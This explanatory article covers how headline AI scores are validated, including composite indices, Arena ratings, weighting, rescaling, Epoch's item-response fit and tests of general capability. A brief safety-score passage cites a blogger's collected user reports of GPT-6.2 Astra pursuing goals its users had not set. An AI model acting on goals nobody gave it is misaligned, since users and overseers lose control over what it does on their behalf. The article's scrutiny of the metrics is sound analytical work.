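# How headline safety and capability scores for AI systems are validated

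## What a headline score is and what it means to validate one

A headline score is the single number that companies, journalists and policymakers often use to publicly sum up an AI model's capability or safety, such as an index value or the share of harmful requests the model refuses. Most headline scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that testers run on many models. Validating a score means gathering evidence on whether it supports the conclusions people draw from it. The methods come mostly from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing, where researchers have faced the same problem with exams and intelligence tests for about a century.

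In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, the highest on the index at the time. The company's page on the model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, puts the median of comparable models at 40. A reader may infer that Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, did better on this set of tests than the other models on the list. The reader would need more evidence to conclude that it is about 60% more capable than the median model, that it would do better on the reader's own work, or that it is safe to use. On the first of these, *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a comparison with school exams. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Scores can put models in roughly the right order even when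 the size of the gaps means very little.

### From construct to published number

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, write the evaluation of a model m on a benchmark Q as three operations:

score(m, Q) = AGGREGATE [ SCORE(m, q) for each q in SELECT(Q) ]

The tester selects items (individual questions or tasks), scores the model's response to each, and aggregates the results. For ordinary accuracy, the tester uses every item, marks each response 0 or 1, and takes the mean. For a composite score, which combines several benchmarks, the tester repeats these steps for each benchmark and makes further decisions before and after.

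The publisher must first define the construct, the property the score should measure. Artificial Analysis describes its construct as language model capability across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. If the definition is loose, nobody can say whether a test belongs in the index. The publisher then chooses benchmarks, which may leave out part of the construct. The nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index are mainly in English and mainly text. The company measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, so a buyer who needs a model for Hindi speech learns little from the score of 65.

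Testers run a model in a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings around it, and changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), announcing the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. Fable 5.2's lead also depends on the setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, but the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that at the lower "xhigh" setting Fable 5.2 drops to 62 and the two models tie. Prompt wording also affects scores, or at least it did for older models. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave Mixtral-8x7B the same science questions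 in two common prompt styles and got 57% with one and 81% with the other. GPT-NeoX-20B did better with the style that gave Mixtral its lower score.

Graders can make mistakes. Biderman and colleagues observe that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models from different developers to grade its largest office-work benchmark, AA-Briefcase, to reduce a judge's bias towards models from its own family.

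Results in different units then need rescaling, and the publisher's choice of range affects how much a gain counts. AA-Briefcase uses Elo, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. Artificial Analysis converts a rating R to (R − 500) / 2000, with a cut-off at each end, and gives the benchmark 15% of the index. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1000 instead, the same gain would add 1.5 points.

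Weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and different but equally reasonable weights may change the order of models with close scores. Combining the results also hides a model's individual strengths and weaknesses. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 12 points behind the leader on the overall index but had the best result on one of the index's coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

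Published scores tend to leave out the conditions of the test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a benchmark of professional work. That figure alone doesn't show that the two models ran at differently named effort settings, or that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in for Fable.

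### Three common kinds of headline score

The Intelligence Index is a composite capability index, as is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Such indices combine scores from tests with right and wrong answers, or at least explicit marking criteria, and their publishers present them as measures of broad ability.

A second kind of score comes from head-to-head votes. On the website Arena, people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for the last full week of November, at 1527 ± 10. Fable 5.2, the leader of the Intelligence Index, came eighth at 1502 ± 8. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 25 points means that voters would choose the Gemini answer about 54% of the time.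 That is a small preference, but the gap is larger than the stated error. The gap between Fable 5.2 and the third-place model, at 1512 ± 8, is within the error. IT之家 adds that the ratings reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability. The Intelligence Index and Arena rankings can both be right because they measure different things. Arena's results also vary by task, and Fable 5.2 came first in its separate ranking for front-end web development.

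Safety scores are usually either a rate, the share of test cases in which a model behaves in a wanted or unwanted way, or a grade assigned to a set of such results. The construct is harder to define here. The research firm SemiAnalysis, as quoted by thezvi, reported an "alignment" score of 37.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the benchmark GDPx, four times Fable 5.2's 9.3%. Much of the gain came from good behavior on healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. But thezvi, who had collected many users' reports of Astra pursuing goals they had not set, judged the model "pretty misaligned" and the metric poor. One blogger's impression does not refute a benchmark, but the disagreement is about what "alignment" covers, and a more precise percentage would not settle it. Some headline safety claims include no number. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's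 new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 did as well as or better than recent models "on most alignment measures", which does not identify the exceptions.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how little a score changes when someone repeats the same measurement. Validity is how well evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of the score. Suppose a tester wants to measure arithmetic and gives a model 500 sums that all appear, with their answers, in its training data. The model gets 98% on both Monday and Tuesday. The score is very reliable but close to worthless as a measure of arithmetic, since the model may only be recalling the answers. Ten newly written sums would require arithmetic, but the score would be less reliable, because the model might get six right on one set of ten and nine on the next.

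A score's noise and its validity can also change separately in practice. Hofmann and colleagues compared several ways of choosing and aggregating benchmark items, using versions of six language models saved at different points in training. They estimated noise from the jumps in a score between one saved version and the next, and validity from how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same capability. Replacing plain accuracy with an ability estimate from item response theory (a family of statistical models that place test-takers' ability and item difficulty on one scale) improved validity. Matching the items to each model's level reduced the jumps. This validity check depends on the quality of the second benchmark, because two benchmarks with the same flaw can produce similar rankings.

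Psychometricians distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity, which a coding benchmark can illustrate. The benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover what programmers do, which experts can judge by reading the tasks. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other coding tests, and discriminant validity if its scores don't depend on things it should not measure, such as the ability to read very long documents. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast something outside the test, such as whether a software project's maintainers will later accept the model's changes.

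Convergent evidence is easy to find for AI models. Lewis notes that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a high correlation between two coding tests is weak evidence that either measures coding in particular. Discriminant evidence therefore deserves more weight than it usually gets.

### Validity belongs to a use

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring a model, which only requires assigning it a number, from measuring it, which requires that the number correspond to some underlying property. It divides the inference from score to property into data, a claim, a warrant and backing. The data might be that a model answered 47 of 60 questions correctly, and the claim might be that it has a certain level of ability. The warrant is the assumption that the questions measure that ability and that the scoring properly converts answers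 into an estimate of it. Backing for the warrant could include expert authorship of the questions, or estimates that stay stable when the tester uses a different subset of questions.

How much evidence a score needs depends on how validity is defined. In the tradition of Lee Cronbach and Samuel Messick, as Truong and Koyejo describe it, validity is a matter of degree and grows with the evidence for the intended interpretation. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom rejects this view. He holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores, regardless of what anyone has shown. On his account, no index can validly measure general capability if no such single property exists.

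The American psychometrician Michael Kane stayed closer to the older tradition. He argued, most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), that we validate a proposed interpretation and use of test scores, not the test itself, and that more ambitious claims require more evidence. An index that fails Borsboom's condition could still support a modest claim, such as that models with higher scores tend to do better on new tasks of the same type. Borsboom's question is legitimate, but Kane's approach is more practical for headline scores because people use the same published number for very different purposes.

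One such use is tracking progress over time. Epoch AI uses its index to compare how long successive models held the lead. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and o1, the next longest, led for a little over three months. This comparison requires evidence that the scale stays consistent as new benchmarks replace old ones, but not that any particular score is high enough for a given purpose.

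To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to know whether it could cause serious harm under some realistic conditions. An average over coding and science tests is almost irrelevant to that question, and even an average over safety tests can be excellent while one dangerous behaviour remains. The same index may therefore be a good record of progress but no basis for a release decision. Artificial Analysis accepts a version of this point. It warns on its methodology page that the Intelligence Index may not apply directly to every use case, and when it released the fifth version of that index, it launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

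### Sampling error and selection error

Two kinds of error can move a score away from the value a tester wants to know. One is sampling error, which arises because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included. If a model would answer a share p of all such questions correctly, its score on n randomly drawn ones has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many questions. For a model at 70%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 40 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. The Intelligence Index includes benchmarks of both sizes, with 40 questions in CritPt v2 (physics) and 1,000 in HLE-Diamond (general knowledge and reasoning). Artificial Analysis runs each physics question five times, which averages out the model's variation between attempts but doesn't reduce the error that comes from which 40 questions are in the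 set.

Selection error arises when someone chooses items or runs after seeing the results. Artificial Analysis started with 70 physics questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, leaving 40. The company discloses this, and its reason was sensible, because questions that every leading model solves cannot separate them. But removing those questions changes what the score means. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models solve the other 30, their scores on the full 70 would be about 84% and 78%, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to 6.

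Evaluators can look at results before choosing items without causing error. The adaptive procedure of Hofmann and colleagues picks each new item based on the model's answers so far, but it follows a rule set in advance, and the ability estimate accounts for the difficulty of the chosen items. A plain average over favourable items has no such correction. Biderman and colleagues describe strong pressure on developers to pick flattering tasks and prompts, because evaluations also serve as advertisements.

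Adding questions to a benchmark reduces only sampling error. Suppose a model would score 80% on five benchmarks and 60% on five others, and its developer reports only the first five. With ten times as many questions in each benchmark, the published average would still be 80%, with a smaller margin of error, while the average over all ten would be 70%. Adding questions helps somewhat when a developer reports the best of several runs, because it shrinks the differences due to chance, but any real differences between the runs remain.

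## How many benchmark results are combined into one number

Most publishers of composite scores either take a weighted average of the test results, as Artificial Analysis does, or fit a statistical model that treats each result as evidence about an underlying ability, as Epoch AI does. The two methods require different data and assumptions.

### Weighted averages

A weighted average multiplies each test score s by a weight w and adds up the results:

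index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights sum to 1

Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 30 on three tests, and model B scores 80, 62 and 40. With equal weights, B leads 60.7 to 60.0. If the publisher gives the first test half the weight and the other two a quarter each, A leads 67.5 to 65.5.

A is 10 points ahead on the first test, 2 behind on the second and 10 behind on the third. If the second and third tests share the remaining weight equally, A has the higher combined score whenever the first test has more than 37.5% of the total weight. A publisher who thinks the first test deserves "a third or a bit more" could therefore rank either model first. A test's influence on the order also depends on how far apart the models score on it. With equal weights, the second test moves the gap between the combined scores by only two-thirds of a point, while each of the others moves it by more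 than three.

A publisher could use a geometric mean instead, which for three tests is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. B then leads by 58.3 to 54.5. An arithmetic mean counts a rise from 30 to 40 the same as a rise from 80 to 90, but a geometric mean gives the first more credit because it is a larger proportional gain. B would stay ahead, by 63.1 to 61.8, even with half the weight on the first test. The geometric mean suits a buyer who needs a model with no serious weakness. However, a zero on any test makes the whole index zero, which is awkward when many models score zero on the hardest tests.

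### The weights in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis uses an arithmetic mean to combine benchmark results into its Intelligence Index. Version 5 of the index has four categories, each of which counts for 25% of the score and contains two or three tests.

| Category | Test | Task | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Multi-week office projects | 91 | 15% |
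| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks in a command-line terminal | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
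| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual recall | 3,000 | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding wrong answers | same 3,000 | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The company averages results within each test before combining the tests, so an item in a small test counts for much more than an item in a large one. One CritPt physics problem is worth 0.25 index points, as much as 25 of HLE-Diamond's general questions, which are worth 0.01 each.

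AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index. The share of correct answers has a weight of 10%, and non-hallucination, which Artificial Analysis defines as 1 minus the hallucination rate, has a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which also include, for example, those it declined to answer.

This split can change which model gains more from the test. VentureBeat reported that, on an earlier version of the test, one of Google's Gemini 3 models had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. If accuracy had the full 15% weight, the Gemini model would get 8.1 index points from this test and Claude 6.5. With the 10/5 split, the Gemini model gets 6.0 and Claude 6.4. The questions have changed since then, so these figures illustrate the effect of the weights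 but don't measure how current models perform.

Under this split, a model that declined every question would outscore one that answered 40% correctly and guessed wrongly on the rest. The first would get the full 5 points for non-hallucination, while the second would get 4 points for accuracy and none for non-hallucination. Whether this ranking is fair depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

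Artificial Analysis uses different weights in its indexes for individual professions. Non-hallucination counts for 15% in finance and law, 10% in healthcare, 5% in strategy and operations, and nothing in engineering or economics. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the operations index but 5% of the legal one. The company says it weights capabilities by how often they appear in a field's real tasks, drawing on a taxonomy of work activities. Frequency is a reasonable starting point, but a rare task can matter more than a common one. A lawyer may spend far more time reading contracts than citing cases and still suffer most from one invented citation. The weights are also all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the company used a good deal of judgement as well.

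### What the stated margin of error covers

When Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, it estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index. According to VentureBeat, this estimate came from experiments with more than ten repeats on certain models. Such repeats measure the variation between runs but not the sampling error from the choice of questions. The company's methodology page for version 5.0.1 gives no confidence interval for the index.

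The choice of questions is probably the larger source of error. If we treat the items in each test as a random sample from a bigger pool and combine the tests' standard errors using the index weights, the standard error for version 5 could be as high as 1.5 points, or a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. This leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose ratings don't fit the simple formula. Nearly all of the error comes from the four coding and science tests, which have half the weight and only 308 items between them.

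At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55. The margin of error on the gaps between them is smaller than if they had taken different tests, because the models answered the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Even so, a one-point lead is weak evidence that the order would stay the same on new questions.

### Rescaling to the best and worst model

Tests often have different ranges. On one, all the models may score between 80 and 90, while on another they may spread from 0 to 40. An obvious remedy is to give the best model on each test 100, the worst 0, and the rest a value in proportion:

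rescaled score = 100 × (score − worst) / (best − worst)

The drawback is that a model's score then depends on which other models are in the ranking. If only A and B are ranked, A gets 100, 0 and 0 on the three tests, and B gets 0, 100 and 100. B's average is 66.7 and A's is 33.3, and B's two-point lead on the second test counts as much as the ten-point gaps on the other two.

A third model, C, scores 84, 22 and 0, which is worse than A on every test. Adding C widens the range of scores on the second and third tests, so A's rescaled scores become 100, 95 and 75, while B's don't change. A now leads B by 90.0 to 66.7, so adding a model that ranks below both has reversed their order.

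Artificial Analysis avoids this on AA-Briefcase by using a fixed range to convert ratings into index scores. The ratings still come from comparisons between models, so the company sets the rating of one model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, to 1000 and freezes each new model's rating when it joins the index. With the range fixed, GPT-5.5 at medium effort always scores 25 out of 100 on this test. Freezing keeps published scores stable, but two models that joined months apart may have been rated against different sets of models. The company also says it may update the range as models improve, which would make new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones.

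### Why Epoch AI doesn't use an average

An average works only if every model has a result on every test. Suppose nobody had run A on the third test. The mean of its two remaining scores would be 75, and A would go from slightly behind B to 14 points ahead because the result from its hardest test was missing. Artificial Analysis solves this by running the tests itself and counting some tasks a model can't do as failures. For instance, a model that can't process images receives only the text of the 272 image questions in HLE-Diamond, but the company still grades it on all 1,000 questions.

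This is impractical for comparisons over several years. Few people want to pay to run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, where it would score close to zero anyway. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Its score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, had 6,802 cells. Only 1,324 contained results, so about four-fifths were empty. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

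The ECI uses item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in the place of single questions. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, on the same scale as capability, and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores should rise with capability along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%.

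Two models with no benchmarks in common can be compared through other models that have taken several benchmarks. Suppose X took only an old test and Y took only a new one, and both scored 50%. A third model, Z, took both and scored 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, Z's results put it 13.9 points above the old test's difficulty and 13.9 below the new test's. The new test is therefore 27.7 points harder, and because X and Y both scored 50%, Y is 27.7 points more capable than X. This comparison relies heavily on Z. If Z had scored 90% on the old test because its training data included some of the answers, the estimated gap between X and Y would grow to about 36 points, even though their own scores were the same.

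### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

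A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 gives 0.966, so the model's predicted score is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.966)), or 72%. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML.

ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145, but it is almost useless for separating models further away. Models at 120 and 125 should both score around 1% or less on ARC-AGI, and no practical number of puzzles would separate them reliably. On WeirdML, they should score about 12% and 16%. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how much task difficulty varies within a benchmark. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model tends to go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a short range of the scale.

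The ECI implied by a score also depends on the benchmark's slope. A score of 72% implies an ECI of about 150 on ARC-AGI and about 157 on WeirdML. A model that scored 72% on both would get an ECI between those values, depending on how much weight the fit gives each benchmark.

### Fitting everything at once

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark results. Its Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and narrows the range to values that would make the observed scores likely. The software draws at least 4,000 sets of plausible values, each with a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets. Epoch doesn't give the software a model's release date, its developer or the amount of computing power used to train it.

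Real scores don't fall exactly on the curve, so the fit needs an assumption about noise. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which keeps scores between 0 and 1, and gives each benchmark its own noise level σ. If a model's expected score is μ, the standard deviation of its actual score is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). On a benchmark with σ = 0.1, this is 10 percentage points for a model expected to score 50% and 6 for one expected to score 90%.

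The fit also determines how much each benchmark counts, whereas the publisher has to choose the weights in an average. Suppose the difficulties and slopes are known, and two models took the same tests. A simplified version of the fit, using only the mean and standard deviation above, ranks the models by a weighted average in which each test's weight is proportional to α/σ². (Epoch's fit uses the full beta distribution, so the match is approximate.) If A and B's three tests are equally steep and equally noisy, B leads, as it did with equal weights. If the first test has ARC-AGI's slope and the others have WeirdML's, the first gets about 57% of the weight, well above the 37.5% threshold, so A leads.

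Epoch AI describes this as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. "Signal" here means how sharply and consistently a benchmark separates models, regardless of how much anyone values the skill it tests. A set of puzzles that separates models sharply and consistently could outweigh a noisy test of medical advice. Data-driven weights are harder for a publisher to adjust in favour of a particular model, but someone still has to decide which tests belong in the index.

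Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its normalised benchmark scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. If the model qualifies, Epoch AI uses all its scores, including the extreme ones. The rule exists because scores near 0 or 1 change little with capability. On ARC-AGI, for example, a model with an ECI of 165 should score about 98.4% and one with an ECI of 175 about 99.8%, a difference of only about 1.4 percentage points. A and B, with three scores each, would not qualify.

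The formula accepts only scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI therefore leaves out benchmarks that produce Elo-style ratings, such as WebDev Arena.

### Anchors and intervals

The fit can't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the published scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and placing every other model in proportion:

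ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Ho and colleagues estimated raw capabilities of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.65 for GPT-5 at high effort and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. With the first two as anchors, GPT-4 would have an ECI of 125.

The choice of 130 and 150 is arbitrary, so ratios between ECI values are meaningless, but differences are meaningful within the statistical model. A 10-point increase in ECI multiplies an AI model's expected odds of success (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, whatever its starting ECI. Epoch AI says that in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But equal increases in ECI do not necessarily bring equal increases in usefulness or economic value.

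Each ECI has a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90% chance of lying in that range. The interval reflects noise in the scores and uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, but not the possibility that the statistical model is wrong or that the available scores are unrepresentative.

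The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval because Epoch AI sets them to 130 and 150 in every draw. Their measurements are still uncertain, but that uncertainty is included in the other models' intervals, which describe each model's position relative to the anchors. The effect is larger for models far from the anchors. If the true raw gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 5% larger than estimated, with everything else the same, a model at 152 would move by about 1 point and a model at 170 by about 2.

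Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is also a risky way to compare them. Errors in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shift the scores of all the models tested on it in the same direction, so the gap between two models may be more certain than either model's score. A better check would count the share of draws in which one model scores higher than the other.

The problem with model C also affects the ECI to some extent. Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, adding a new model or benchmark can slightly change the score of an old model that nobody has retested. The change should usually be much smaller than with best-and-worst rescaling, since the addition is only one piece of evidence among many. Anyone quoting an ECI should still give the date.

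### Changes since the 2025 paper

Epoch uses the same formula as the 2025 paper but now fits it differently. Ho and colleagues used least squares, choosing the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, but didn't require the remaining scores to be in the informative middle range.

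The paper's error bars also aren't comparable to the current 90% intervals. Each bar ends where moving one model's capability away from its best estimate makes the fit 5% worse. This shows how sensitive the fit is to that model's value, but it doesn't correspond to any stated probability. A wider or narrower range today therefore doesn't mean that the evidence about a model has changed.

Ho and colleagues also warned that their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and most scores lay on the flat part of the curve. Bayesian fitting can show this uncertainty as wider intervals, but it isn't a substitute for the missing results.

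### What each method assumes

To publish a weighted average, the publisher needs complete results and has to defend the weights, but does not have to claim that the tests measure the same thing. An average of coding and physics scores can summarize a chosen set of tasks, just as a consumer price index combines the prices of bread and bus fares, which need not share any underlying property.

The ECI can handle missing scores, but only if whether a score is missing has little to do with how high it is. If developers publish their models' high scores and withhold the low ones, the ECI will tend to overrate those models. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and tries to reduce it by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are high or low.

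The ECI also assumes that one underlying ability accounts for the scores. Under its formula, if A is more capable than B, A should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. In our example, A scores 10 points higher than B on the first test and 10 points lower on the third. A weighted average can include both gaps as real strengths and weaknesses, but under the ECI's formula at least one must be noise, even if both would recur every time the tests were run. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't cleanly capture what AI models can do, and that they chose one mainly for simplicity, to see whether it would still be informative.

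## Testing whether a capability score measures general capability

Both methods will turn almost any table of scores into an index, even if the tests in it have little in common. The claim that the index measures general capability therefore needs separate evidence. Researchers have tested this claim by checking how much of the variation between models a single factor explains, whether the index stays similar when the benchmarks change, and how well it predicts scores on other tests and outcomes outside testing.

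### How much a single factor explains

If one general ability underlies the scores, different benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on its method reverse these two figures.) Benchmarks in different categories therefore agree almost as well as those in the same category, as we would expect if one general ability underlies both.

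Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, uses principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum, or component, captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard maths), so it works much like an overall average.

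The second component had high values for models that were good at using computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and hard maths. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 was at the other end. Epoch compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce. The second component was borderline, and those after it looked like noise.

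Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their own fit. The fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and overestimated several Claude models' scores on GeoBench, which uses images. So some of the variation that the ECI formula treats as noise probably reflects real differences between models.

Epoch filled the gaps in its table with estimates from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by running 65 models on every one of 109,564 items. Their dataset, WILD, covers 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. One factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three factors were larger than random data would produce.

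These percentages depend on the tests as well as the models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found that two components explained 90% of the variance across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but that it took eight to explain the same share across 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. A publisher could therefore make an index look more general by filling it with similar tests.

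The correlation between two skills also depends on the range of release dates. Suppose developers improve coding and medical skill by the same amount each year, but the two skills vary independently among models released on the same day, each with a standard deviation equal to one year's progress. The correlation between them would be 0.84 among models released evenly over eight years, but 0.08 among models released evenly over a single year.

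Epoch AI's data on time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. A buyer choosing between current models needs to know the correlation among those models alone, which is probably lower than 0.73.

### When people and models find different things hard

A single difficulty scale also requires test-takers to agree, apart from noise, on which tests are harder. AI models agree with each other fairly well, but people and models often disagree. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, while skilled people without the relevant training score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% they would get by guessing. Many models have scored higher on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

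Suppose a person scores 95% on the puzzles and 22% on the science questions, and a model scores 30% and 80%. In the ECI formula, a score above 50% means that the test-taker's capability exceeds the test's difficulty. The puzzles would therefore have to be easier than the science questions to fit the person's scores and harder to fit the model's, which is impossible whatever difficulties and slopes are chosen.

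One response is to estimate several abilities for each test-taker. In a 2026 extension of the ECI, analysts added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and estimated four abilities: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering questions from older benchmarks. The best models ranked above every human group on science but below the experts on puzzles. The four-ability version also predicted omitted scores much better than a single index did.

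The evidence that people and models need more than one scale is much stronger than the evidence for these four particular abilities. Only 6% of the table contained scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the analysts required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and favored results that put each new model above its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. An ECI can still be useful for ranking models, but it is not a sound basis for calling a model "as capable as" a person.

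### Dropping benchmarks and refitting

A measure of general ability shouldn't depend much on which tests its publisher included. Ho and colleagues checked this by randomly dropping some of their benchmarks, refitting the statistical model and estimating how fast capability was rising. They repeated this 100 times but don't state what share of the benchmarks they dropped. The median estimate was 0.54 capability units a year, against 0.55 in the main analysis, and the 95% interval across the 100 selections ran from 0.43 to 0.64. Based on the paper's estimates for the two ECI anchors, 0.55 units is about 13 points on the published scale.

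This is good evidence that the trend doesn't come from a handful of benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about individual models. The researchers resampled whole benchmarks, not models or questions, and the trend can stay the same while two models swap places. The top ten models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. Ho and colleagues also think the pool of benchmarks probably leans towards maths and reasoning, and dropping benchmarks at random leaves that lean in place on average.

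The choice of period changed the estimated trend more than a typical random selection did. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 results from before 2023, the estimate fell to 0.42 units a year, just below the interval. The difference may reflect a real change in the pace of progress rather than an unstable index, because their data also suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Either way, the estimate of 0.55 units a year describes a particular period.

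They also changed the anchor benchmark, and the estimates barely moved. This was an easy test to pass, because the choice of anchor can affect the models' relative positions only through the fit's small penalty on extreme values.

Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would in effect double its weight in the fit, without adding any new questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest fitting individual questions in future. Until then, the index can depend on whether a publisher lists a suite as one benchmark or five.

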